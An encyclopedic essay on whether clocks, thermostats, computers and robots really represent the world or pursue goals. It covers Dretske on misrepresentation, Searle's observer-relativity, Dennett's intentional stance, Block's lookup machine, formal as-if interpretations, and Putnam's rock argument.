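# Does a machine really tell the time or pursue a goal, or do we only describe it so?

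## What it means to say that a machine tells the time or has a goal

Whether machines and simple organisms really have goals, or really represent the world, is a long-standing question in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of biology. It arises because people ordinarily say that a watch tells the time, that a thermostat tries to keep a room warm, or that a trained program wants to reach a target, though most of them would not credit these things with minds. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true, when they are true. Some look to the people who use or describe the system, some to the process that built or bred it, and some to the way its parts work together now. The disagreement extends to biology, psychology and robotics, where researchers routinely speak of goals and representations. Clocks are a convenient place to begin because everyone agrees that they can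 be wrong, though hardly anyone thinks they have minds.

### Three timepieces

A sundial is a rod that casts a shadow on a plate, with lines marking where the shadow falls at each hour. In early November, a well-made sundial runs about sixteen minutes ahead of a clock that keeps mean time at the same longitude, and in mid-February about fourteen minutes behind it, because the Earth's orbit is an ellipse and its axis is tilted. Someone with a train to catch would call the November reading wrong, while someone who wants to know when the sun is highest would call it right and the clock wrong. Both are looking at the same sundial, so the standard they judge it by must come from something other than the sundial itself.

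Suppose a traveller flies from Tokyo to Lisbon in January without resetting her wristwatch. At noon in Lisbon it shows nine o'clock. The watch is nine hours out if she forgot to reset it, but exactly right if she left it on Tokyo time so that she would know when to ring her family. The wheels turn the same way in both cases, and only what she means to use the watch for is different.

Users can decide which time a clock should show, but their decision does not make its hands keep step with that time. A clock stopped at ten past ten is correct twice a day. Someone who looks at it then comes away with a true belief, but the clock has not told her the time, since she would have seen the same hands at four. Reading the clock as showing another country's time, which helped with the watch, does not help here, because the hands would not keep step with that time either.

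A *capacity* is something that a system can do and can also fail at. Telling the time is a capacity, and the stopped clock has lost it. Capacities include much more than thought. In the discussion under *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Gualtiero Piccinini counts playing chess and planning holidays as clear cases of cognitive capacities, and photosynthesis and blood circulation as clear cases of non-cognitive ones. He sees no sharp boundary between the two groups. An *attribution* is an observer's statement that a system has a capacity, and it can be false. Someone who hangs the stopped clock in a waiting room, believing that it works, attributes to it a capacity that it lacks.

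### Content and error

The stopped clock's face still means something, though. Anyone who can read a clock will read it as ten past ten. The *content* of a system's state is what the state is about, for example that it is now dawn. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content is false, as when a clock shows the wrong hour.

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. A car's tachometer and a doorbell both qualify. Dretske distinguished what such a system represents (its topic) from how it represents that thing (its comment). The topic of a fuel gauge is the petrol in the tank, and its comment may be that the tank is almost empty. The comment of the traveller's watch is "nine o'clock" throughout,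 and her intention decides whether its topic is the time in Tokyo, where the comment is true, or in Lisbon, where it is false.

For systems that also control something, Dretske asked in addition whether the comment contributes to that control. A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, but what it depicts plays no part in covering the hole, because a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well.

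Error matters because mere correlation is so common. Spots on the face correlate with measles, and expanding metal correlates with a rise in temperature. Dretske called these natural signs. Feser (2010), explaining Dretske's view, says they are not enough because a natural sign signifies whatever causes it and so cannot misrepresent anything. If a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ringing is a natural sign of whatever set it off, and it is accurate as a sign of that. It counts as a false alarm only because people installed the bell to signal that someone is at the door.

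Likewise, a thing that cannot get the time wrong is not telling the time, however closely it tracks the sun. The shadow of a tree crosses a field as regularly as the shadow of a sundial's rod crosses the dial. But if a storm bends the trunk, the tree's shadow falls elsewhere without being wrong, whereas a sundial with a bent rod is wrong until somebody straightens it. Correlation has even more trouble accounting for thought. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives the example of Santa Claus, whom people think about even though nothing can correlate with, or descend causally from, someone who does not exist.

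Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, though the term has no special tie to intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Brentano introduced the idea in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. *Derived intentionality* is the aboutness that a thing owes to the purposes of its makers or users, and printed words are the usual example. Clock faces have it too, but they differ from words much as gauges differ from maps and codes in a classification by Dretske, which Scaruffi summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*. People supply the function in both classes, but a causal link already ties a gauge to what it shows. A sundial is a gauge in this sense. The sun moves the shadow whether or not anyone looks, and people make the shadow's position count as a reading. Van Moer complains that most philosophers overlook this possibility, that a thing's intentionality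 may be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer.

Failing to reach a goal is different from giving a false reading. Beliefs are true or false, while desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes, are satisfied or not, and a system carries out a motor instruction correctly or incorrectly. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi separate an unfulfilled desire from a misrepresentation with the example of someone who wants a horse in an empty field but has made no mistake about the field. A robot vacuum cleaner can miss its charging dock without misrepresenting anything, because a chair blocks its path, or through a misrepresentation, because its stored map puts the dock in the wrong room. Both descriptions assume that the goal was the dock and not, say, the corner where it usually stands. The dispute about a goal-seeking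 machine is therefore over which outcome counts as success, just as the dispute about a clock is over which time it ought to show.

### Four questions about minds in robots

In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) separated four questions that researchers studying how people deal with robots had often confused. The questions are whether robots have minds, whether people believe they do, which mental states people ascribe to robots when explaining their behavior, and whether those ascriptions help people predict what a robot will do next.

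People can ascribe a mind to something without believing that it has one. A viewer who watches Donald Duck chase two chipmunks over stolen popcorn explains the chase by Donald's anger, but knows that Donald has no mental states. Thellman and Ziemke note that a person who has described a robot's behaviour in mental terms may likewise deny, when asked outright, that the robot has a mind. Direct questioning is therefore a poor method, since the person may mistake a question about how to describe the robot for a question about what it really is. To test whether ascribing mental states is useful, they recommend a version of the false-belief task. A participant sees an agent observe a situation, sees the situation change while the agent is away, and must then predict what the agent will do. A correct prediction has to be based on what the agent believes, because the changed facts would lead to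 a different one.

Evidence is very uneven across the four questions. Thellman and Ziemke considered it settled that people explain robots in mental terms, but held that the usefulness of doing so was largely unassessed. A later review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, covered 155 empirical studies and found much variety in how researchers described and approached the subject. Yet Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, reports that few studies of human-robot interaction have tried to find out whether people believe that robots really have minds. This weakens one of Thellman and Ziemke's arguments for separating the questions, which was that they knew of no evidence that such beliefs affect people's predictions. If few researchers have looked, the lack of evidence shows little. The questions are still separate, because the Donald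 Duck example is enough to establish that. And no amount of data on what people say or believe about a robot could settle whether it has a mind, unless people's saying so is what makes it true.

### What depends on an observer

Some philosophers hold that many of the features we attribute to things depend on us, and John Searle gave this view its best-known form. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguished features that are intrinsic to the world from features that exist only relative to people who use or regard things in some way. A screwdriver, for example, has a mass and a chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. His rough test is to ask whether the feature could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient creatures.

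An *observer-relative* claim, in this sense, can still be factually right or wrong, unlike a matter of opinion such as whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. Anyone can check that the object is a screwdriver, and a person who denies it is mistaken. Likewise, the traveller who forgot to reset her watch cannot defend its reading as her own point of view. Once she uses it to keep an appointment in Lisbon, it is nine hours out, as any passer-by can confirm.

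A fact can be relational without being observer-relative. The Alps would lie north of the site of Rome even if there had never been any observers, because the Earth's rotation determines which way is north. Searle's own list of intrinsic facts includes the fact that the moon causes the tides, which is a relation between two bodies. Similarly, the hour hand of a good watch goes round twice for every mean solar day, which is a relation between two moving things. So the fact that telling the time involves something outside the watch does not show that it involves an observer.

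Searle extended the distinction beyond tools, arguing that all functions are observer-relative, including those that biologists find in the body. In his view, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but calling this its *function* adds a judgement that survival is worth having. If people valued thumping noises above all else, the noisiest heart would be the best one. He acknowledged that many biologists and philosophers of biology disagree.

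He counted makers and designers among the "observers and users", along with owners, buyers and sellers. His term "observer-relative" therefore covers both what a watchmaker intended and what the wearer intends now, and the traveller's case shows that these can differ. The article *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* raises a related objection, that calling a screwdriver observer-relative is either false or trivial, since its designers shaped it on purpose and it really does draw out screws. It is clearer to call a feature observer-relative only when it is true of a system in relation to someone who uses, interprets or describes it, and to treat the maker's contribution as part of the system's *construction history*, meaning the natural selection, design, training or accident that produced it.

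### Three grounds and three questions

With those terms fixed, there are three candidates for what makes an attribution true.

On the most permissive view, a machine tells the time or has a goal if an observer can interpret it that way. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes a version in which a state carries information if and only if some mapping assigns it a content, and adds that an account of the mind needs more than that. Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as a rational agent when doing so predicts its behaviour also belongs here, as does Searle's claim that even computation exists only relative to an observer.

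On one view, a part has a function because its past effects explain why it is there, so its function depends on its construction history. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, credits such theories with explaining error better than other naturalistic theories do. They are controversial because they imply that an organism's past affects the content of its present thoughts.

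Some accounts define representation and function by a system's present organisation, not its history. In *Representing Time of Day*, Bechtel (2011) locates representations in control systems, where one part carries information used to regulate another. He holds that such a state represents even if the controller evolved by chance drift rather than selection. In related theories, a part's function is whatever it now does to maintain the system that maintains it.

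Dretske had a general objection to the idea that a system has meaning or goals because people interpret it that way. In an essay quoted at length in *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he argued that understanding thought requires a recipe for it, and that a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient. Interpreting is a kind of thinking, so it cannot be an ingredient of thought. The objection applies to any system that is supposed to be a thinker in its own right, but not to a watch, because explaining what a watch means in terms of what people think is not circular.

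Three questions bring out the differences between the grounds, and they apply to a thermostat as much as to a chatbot:

1. Would the system have the capacity if nobody interpreted it?
2. Would observers with different interests agree on what the capacity is?
3. Would an exact duplicate with another history have it too?

The question about a world without interpreters is an old one. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresantation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, describes a received view that no information passes between two events once no intelligent life remains to read one as a sign of the other. Dretske rejected this view because he thought it confused information with the kind of meaning words have. The question is also narrower than Searle's test, which imagines that there had never been any people and so removes the watchmaker as well as the wearer. A watch still ticking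 in an empty house has no interpreters, but someone did design it to tell the time, so a person who grounds its capacity in design can say that it still does.

Agreement is informative only when the people who agree have different interests. Suppose a traveller in Lisbon is wearing a watch set to Tokyo time. Everyone at her tram stop will agree that the watch is wrong, because they all want the same tram, but her family in Tokyo will say it is right. If a repairer tests the watch and finds that it gains two seconds a day, they can all agree on that, whichever city's time they use.

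Suppose an accident produced an exact copy of a watch, with no maker. If a watch's history is what makes it tell the time, the copy's hands have no purpose and cannot be wrong. If interpretation is what matters, the copy tells the time as soon as someone starts using it. If present organisation is what matters, the copy and the original must be treated alike, but it may be that neither tells the time. Bechtel requires a controller that regulates something, and an ordinary wristwatch regulates only its own gears. Taken strictly, his criterion implies that neither watch represents the hour, unless the wearer who acts on it counts as part of the system. If the same movement were wired to a boiler's switch, it would have something to control.

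## The thermostat and the intentional stance

A thermostat, unlike a wristwatch, controls something. An old-fashioned one contains a strip of two metals that shrink at different rates as the room cools, which makes the strip bend. When it bends far enough, it touches a contact and completes the circuit that fires the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. People say that such a device wants the room at 20 °C and that it fires the boiler because it thinks the room is too cold. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, saw only a difference of degree between saying this of a thermostat and saying it of a person. In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent.

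### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett called his strategies for predicting behaviour *stances*. A person who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its material make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. For the thermostat, that means measuring the strip, looking up how much each metal expands when heated, and calculating the temperature at which the strip and the contact will meet. The method works even in conditions no designer had in mind, such as Dennett's example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium.

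In the *design stance*, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes that the device works as its makers intended. If the dial is at 20, the predictor expects the boiler to come on when the room is colder than that and go off when it is warmer. This prediction requires only a glance at the dial, and it is the same whether the box contains a metal strip or a chip. But if the contact has corroded, the prediction fails and the predictor has to go back to the physics.

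The *intentional stance* adds the assumption that the thermostat is a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Its only sensor is on the wall of the hall, so it can have beliefs about little more than whether the hall is too cold. It ought to want the hall to be at 20 °C. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would satisfy that desire if its beliefs were true. If someone puts a hot lamp under the thermostat, it will believe that the hall is warm and leave the boiler off, even though the hall is cold. Dennett's rule is to begin by attributing the relevant truths that a system's experience has made available to it, so a false belief needs a special explanation, which in this case is the lamp.

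Each stance takes less effort than the one before but adds an assumption that may turn out false. For a thermostat, the intentional stance saves very little effort. Dennett called the intentional description of it a handy crutch for people with limited mechanical aptitude, and agreed that engineers can do without it. The stance saves much more effort with a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move circuit by circuit, but anyone who plays chess can ask which moves are good, and in a typical position perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

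### More sensors, fewer readings

Even someone willing to credit a thermostat with beliefs will hesitate to say exactly what it believes, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Dennett suggested replacing those words with letters, so that the device believes that the A is too F and that it should therefore do K. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it had other attachments. Nothing inside it is specific to temperature rather than water or speed, and its state concerns this particular boiler only because a wire connects the two.

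Dennett then imagined improving the device with an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Nobody could now unplug this machine and set it to run a water tank. An interpretation of its internal states must make sense of all these inputs, inferences and purchases together, so each addition rules out some of the interpretations that were possible before. Following John McCarthy, Dennett compared this to breaking a cipher, where a longer text makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherings will both fit.

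Dennett found no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real representation begins. Along the way, the number of rival interpretations of a system's states falls until only one is left in practice, though never in principle. This is a good argument about the content of those states, but it assumes that even the simple thermostat has belief-like states of some kind, and support for that assumption has to come from prediction.

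### The lectern and the Martians

If prediction is the test, almost anything seems to pass it. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern is a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put.

He answered that this interpretation predicts nothing we did not already know. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions we have no other practical way to get.

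But whether there is "no other practical way" to predict something depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, just as the rest of us can predict a lectern without it, and a sufficiently clever being might not need it for us. In a version of this worry that Dennett took up from the philosopher Robert Nozick, Martians can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. It would seem to follow that we are believers only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett thought it intolerable that something should be a believer to one observer and not to a cleverer one.

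Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. Yet countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market, because they too would have been orders for 500 shares. Unless the Martians see this, they do not know what their separate predictions have in common. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, confirms that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by computing every turn and near-collision on the route, and cannot understand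 how the human made it with so little information.

For thermostats, this reply proves less than Dennett needs. A Martian who tracked the atoms in a metal strip, a mercury switch and a chip would miss that all three turn on a boiler when a room is cold. But the design stance captures that too, without mentioning belief. The Martian example is a reason to accept objective patterns above the level of physics, but it doesn't settle whether a given pattern is one of belief and desire.

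### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the notion of a pattern more exact. He printed six frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, and random noise changed some of the dots. The pattern forms five black bars, which are crisp in frames with little noise and blurred in frames with more. In the last frame, no one can see the bars.

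Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule with a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it needs about 730, and if half are wrong, it needs the full 900, so knowing the rule saves no bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Beliefs and desires are real patterns if using them to describe a system shortens the account of what it does by enough to justify the errors.

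He showed how large the saving can be with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if two are on, and otherwise goes off or stays off. Someone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid without error. In principle, a configuration of about ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. Predicting its next move by the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, but a chess player who recognised what the configuration was doing could predict the move by looking for the best one.

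Two observers may find different patterns in the same data. Jones sees the bars and accepts the noise. Brown has found a regularity in the noise itself, so his description is longer and he makes fewer mistakes. If both bet on the next dot at odds that allow for their own error rates, both can get rich, and Dennett saw no ground for calling only one of the patterns real. Brown and Jones may likewise have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They may agree about most of her beliefs and predict her behavior about equally well over the years, yet disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself. Whoever is wrong on a given occasion attributes the error to noise. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett objected that the choice of scale never changes a prediction, whereas Brown and Jones do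 predict different things. He held that in such a case no deeper fact settles what Ella really believes, and the choice between the patterns is up to the observer.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Dennett's criterion concerns what a system does, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, while only one behaved intelligently, because their internal processing differed. Block describes a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible hour-long conversation in which one party comes across as sensible. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It works nothing out, yet anyone who treated it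 as a rational agent would predict its behavior very well.

One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the other party speaks thirty times in the hour and has only a hundred possible remarks each time, the machine needs answers for 10<sup>60</sup> conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett had argued, though not about Block's machine, that each small increase in what a system can handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a finite brain must be using some compact and extendable way of representing things. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence of the right sort of organisation, but it is only evidence. Dennett claimed that being predictable in this way is *all there is* to being a believer, and a machine that nobody could build is a fair counterexample to that claim, provided that it is conceivable.

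According to another reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This reply has some merit. The machine has no responses after the first hour, and it cannot see, so if its room catches fire, its remarks will not change unless someone types that there is a fire. Compared with the improved thermostat, it has very few links to the world. Yet Block could extend the table to cover a lifetime and add camera images to the entries. Each extension would make the machine's behaviour more like a person's, though it would still only be retrieving entries. Anyone who still denies that it thinks must be relying on its present organisation, which is relevant under Dennett's criterion only as far as it affects prediction.

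### Useful fictions and rational robots

Critics have often called Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who thinks beliefs are only convenient devices for prediction. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, reads him this way and cites his 1978 description of beliefs as "idealised fictions". But in 1981 Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", and ten years later he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which one critic had called useful fictions and Fred Dretske had called perfectly real. Dennett thought the useful question was what distinguishes centres of gravity from an equally well-defined point, such as the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost. Unlike that point, which is of no use to anyone, centres of gravity are useful in physics.

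Dennett declined to say whether this made him a realist. If a real belief has to be a separate item in the head, as Jerry Fodor held, then prediction alone cannot establish that there are any. Dennett regarded the existence of such items as a further empirical hypothesis that might well turn out partly true. But he could still distinguish beliefs from astrological influences, because people who bet on what others will do, given what those others believe and want, tend to win, whereas astrologers make money only by selling their predictions. This is a good answer to the charge that people's beliefs are fictions, but a weak one to the same charge about a thermostat's desires, since someone who bets on those desires does no better than someone who has read the dial.

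Datteri's main complaint is that experiments on how people see robots have tested only the first of the intentional stance's two assumptions, that a system has beliefs and desires and that it acts rationally on them. In the most developed questionnaire, participants choose between two descriptions of each of 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub, but their choices do not show whether they expect the robot to act rationally. An observer can make either assumption without the other. Someone might think that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its dock is in the kitchen, but predict that it will turn towards the kitchen because robots of this type always do, rather than because doing so would be rational. Someone can also say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range, and that it does so optimally, without crediting it with a desire.

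Dennett never defined rationality. Datteri quotes him: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". Datteri concludes that two observers who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a robot may still predict different actions, which is awkward for a theory that relies entirely on prediction.

### A thermostat with two sets of beliefs

Several researchers have supplied the missing standard in mathematical form. They study *as-if interpretation*, which means describing a system as though it had beliefs and goals, without claiming that it really has them. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the system's physics is known and ask whether an account of its beliefs and goal is consistent with that physics, rather than whether the intentional stance predicts better than physics does.

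Their machine receives inputs, changes its internal state, and gives outputs that depend only on that state. The interpreter invents a set of hidden conditions that the world might be in, a model of how these conditions change and produce the machine's inputs, and a reward for each combination of condition and action. The interpreter also invents a map that assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions, and treats these probabilities as the machine's beliefs. The interpretation then has to meet two requirements.

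- **The beliefs must follow Bayes' theorem.** When input *i* takes the machine from state *m* to state *m′*, the probability that *m′* assigns to a hidden condition *h′* must equal P(*h′* and *i*, given *m*) / P(*i*, given *m*).
- **The actions must be optimal.** In every state, the output must be the action that maximises expected total reward according to the beliefs in that state, with later rewards counting for less.

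A problem of this form is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the POMDP of the title. The hidden conditions and the rewards need not exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never receives a reward.

A thermostat with two states, ON and OFF, is enough to show how the test works. The boiler runs in ON and stops in OFF. At each step the sensor sends "low" or "high". "Low" puts the thermostat in ON and "high" puts it in OFF, whatever its previous state. Here are two interpretations.

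| | Ordinary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor delivers "low" when the room is | cold | warm |
| Belief in state ON | the room is certainly cold | the room is certainly warm |
| Belief in state OFF | the room is certainly warm | the room is certainly cold |
| One point for each step of | burning in a cold room or resting in a warm one | burning in a warm room or resting in a cold one |

The ordinary interpretation meets both requirements. After the sensor reads "low", anyone who trusts it must be certain that the room is cold. The machine is then in ON, the state that stands for that certainty, and it burns, which earns the point. The same reasoning applies to "high", so the machine earns a point at every step, and no policy could earn more.

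The reversed interpretation passes by the same reasoning. It describes a thermostat that likes to heat warm rooms and leave cold ones cold. Its beliefs about the temperature would be false in a real house, but Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct. The strength of the beliefs can also vary. Suppose the room is cold or warm at random at each step, with equal chances, and the sensor is right four times in five. Then Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.8 that the room is cold after "low". If ON stands for that weaker belief, burning is still the better choice, so this interpretation also passes.

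Some interpretations fail. If the goal were to burn fuel at every step, the machine would act against it whenever it was in OFF. The physics therefore limits how an observer can interpret the machine, but it does not determine one set of beliefs and one goal. The remaining interpretations need not be equally good. Dennett's rule of starting with the truths that experience makes available favours the ordinary interpretation over the reversed one, because the sensor responds to cold. This reason depends on the thermostat's connection to its surroundings, which Biehl and Virgo deliberately left out.

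### Every system has a goal it cannot miss

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, set aside the machine's internal states as well and considered only how its outputs depend on its inputs. The interpreter imagines an environment that responds to the machine's actions and in which a "success" may occur at any step, though the machine may be unable to detect it. The machine behaves as if it were pursuing that success if no other behaviour would make at least one success more likely.

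Every system passes this test for some environment. For example, if success is guaranteed whatever the system does, then whatever it does is optimal. For a *deterministic* system, one that never acts at random, there is even an environment in which only its actual behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it destroys all chance of success. The lectern example makes the same point without a proof. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent in such terms would often be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another.

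We can partly rank descriptions of a system by how much they compress its behaviour. To describe an environment that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, we have to specify that behaviour, so the description is no shorter than a plain record of it and, by Dennett's criterion, adds no pattern. But the descriptions of the ordinary and reversed thermostats are equally long, so we cannot use compression to choose between them.

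The framework also shows how closely belief and goal depend on each other. Suppose a system's first action has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to situation X, and otherwise fails and leads to situation Y. The system cannot tell which situation it is in. Action A would succeed in X, and action B would succeed in Y. Only one success counts, so a second one in X would be worthless, and the system should choose B even though it is probably in X. An observer who saw only that choice could reasonably conclude that the system was sure it was in Y. In general, the beliefs that McGregor and colleagues can always attribute to a system after each step are those a Bayesian would reach by assuming that success has not happened yet.

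The proofs are in a sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which also questions some researchers' proposal that agents can in principle be told from non-agents by their behaviour. That doubt is justified if we allow every environment an interpreter can imagine. A researcher who first restricts the goals and environments can still get an informative answer, but it will depend partly on the restriction. Attempts to quantify goal-directedness have the same problem.

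None of this mathematics excludes Block's machine. McGregor and colleagues test only behaviour. Biehl and Virgo's test depends on internal state, but a machine whose state is a complete record of the conversation so far can pass it, because that record determines what a Bayesian with a given model should believe. If the stored replies are also optimal for some goal, the machine counts as an agent for as long as its table lasts.

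### Would it want the room warm if nobody said so?

On Dennett's view, a thermostat would keep its goal even if nobody interpreted it. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of fact. Dennett defined a pattern as something that could be recognised, so his view still refers to possible observers, though it doesn't require actual ones. However, the design stance would work just as well in an empty house. Without interpreters, the thermostat would certainly still tend to bring the room back to 20 °C, but Dennett gives little reason to call this tendency a desire rather than temperature regulation.

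Observers with different interests can agree on what a thermostat will do but disagree about its goal. A tenant may say that the thermostat tries to keep her warm, and a landlord that it tries to keep his fuel bill down. Both can predict when the boiler will come on, and either can check the other's predictions. But suppose the sensor sticks on a mild day and the boiler stays off. The tenant, who is a little chilly, says that the thermostat has failed, while the landlord says that it is working well. Dennett would expect their disagreement to shrink if the device were more like his improved thermostat, which has more ways to learn about its tenants and act for them.

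A duplicate of the thermostat that came about by accident, wired to the same boiler, would be just as predictable, so Dennett has to credit it with the same beliefs and desires. Biehl and Virgo likewise ignore how a machine came about, and contrast their approach with an algorithm by Kenton and colleagues that takes this into account. Dennett appealed to design and evolution to explain why the intentional stance works, not to define what it is to be a believer. The copy is harder to deal with once it breaks. If the original's contact corrodes for good, we say that the thermostat no longer does what it is for. The copy was never for anything, and once its contact corrodes, the best prediction is that it will do nothing, like the lectern.

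## The wall that runs a word processor

A thermostat can contain a metal strip or a chip, but it has to switch something when the temperature changes. Computers seem less tied to a particular physical effect. Engineers could in principle build one from cogs or water pipes, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested trained pigeons. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) thought this should worry anyone who believes the brain is a computer. He argued that a physical effect makes something a thermostat or a carburettor, but that something is a computer only because someone can treat its states as symbols. By that standard, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time.

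### From symbols to the wall

Searle began with Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine works on a tape of 0s and 1s, and at each step it can rewrite a symbol or move the tape by one square. A laptop contains only physical states such as voltages, not 0s and 1s, but it still fits the definition because people can treat some of those states as 0 and others as 1.

Searle's next premise was that no physical property makes a state a symbol. Ned Block had described one gate in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, and another operated by a cat pulling on its leash. The two gates can do the same computation although their symbols share no physical feature. Someone therefore has to assign the symbols. Searle concluded that nobody could *discover* that a brain computes the way biologists discovered that leaves photosynthesise.

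If people can assign symbols however they like, even a wall counts as running a word processor. Searle held that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules has the same formal structure as the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain is supposed to run.

Searle's argument did not depend on the wall, however. He thought a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude it, but someone would still have to assign the symbols. His critics therefore have two claims to answer. One is that everything runs every program, which would make it trivial to say that a brain or a laptop runs one. The other is that nothing runs a program except in relation to someone who interprets it.

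Searle allowed one kind of computation that needs no outside interpreter. A person doing long division consciously follows the rules, which explains what she writes, whereas a machine only behaves as if it were following them. Programmers do explain a computer's response to a key by saying which text editor it was running. Searle compared this to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. In his view, both explanations work by referring indirectly to what somebody intended.

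Preston objects in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, but Searle himself used that as an example of an intrinsic fact in 1990. He later claimed that functions, too, are assigned by people, but that claim covered only what a heart is *supposed* to do.

### A rock as a set of traffic lights

Searle gave no proof that the wall contains the right pattern, but Hilary Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim two years earlier, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes the theorem: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". The proof counted against the idea that mental states are computational states. According to Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, Putnam had done more than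 any other philosopher in the 1960s and 1970s to establish that idea.

A *finite automaton* is a device with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. If it has no inputs, the next state depends only on the present one. A simple set of traffic lights, for example, has three states and changes from green to amber, amber to red, and red back to green. An *open* system, such as a rock, is one that outside influences can reach.

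Putnam's own example had two states, but his method also works for the lights. He assumed that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep disturbing it. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s6, which ends at 12:06. These sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs. We can then define "green" as being in any state from s1 or s4, "amber" as being in any state from s2 or s5, and "red" as being in any state from s3 or s6.

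| Minute beginning | State of the rock | State of the lights |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | green |
| 12:01 | s2 | amber |
| 12:02 | s3 | red |
| 12:03 | s4 | green |
| 12:04 | s5 | amber |
| 12:05 | s6 | red |

The rock goes through the lights' states in the right order. Putnam added that each state causes the next, because the rock's condition at one moment, together with all outside influences on it, determines what it does next. So the rock meets his standard for being a set of traffic lights. If we swap the definitions of "amber" and "red", the same rock runs the lights backwards. Dividing the time into more, shorter intervals would let it run an automaton with any number of states.

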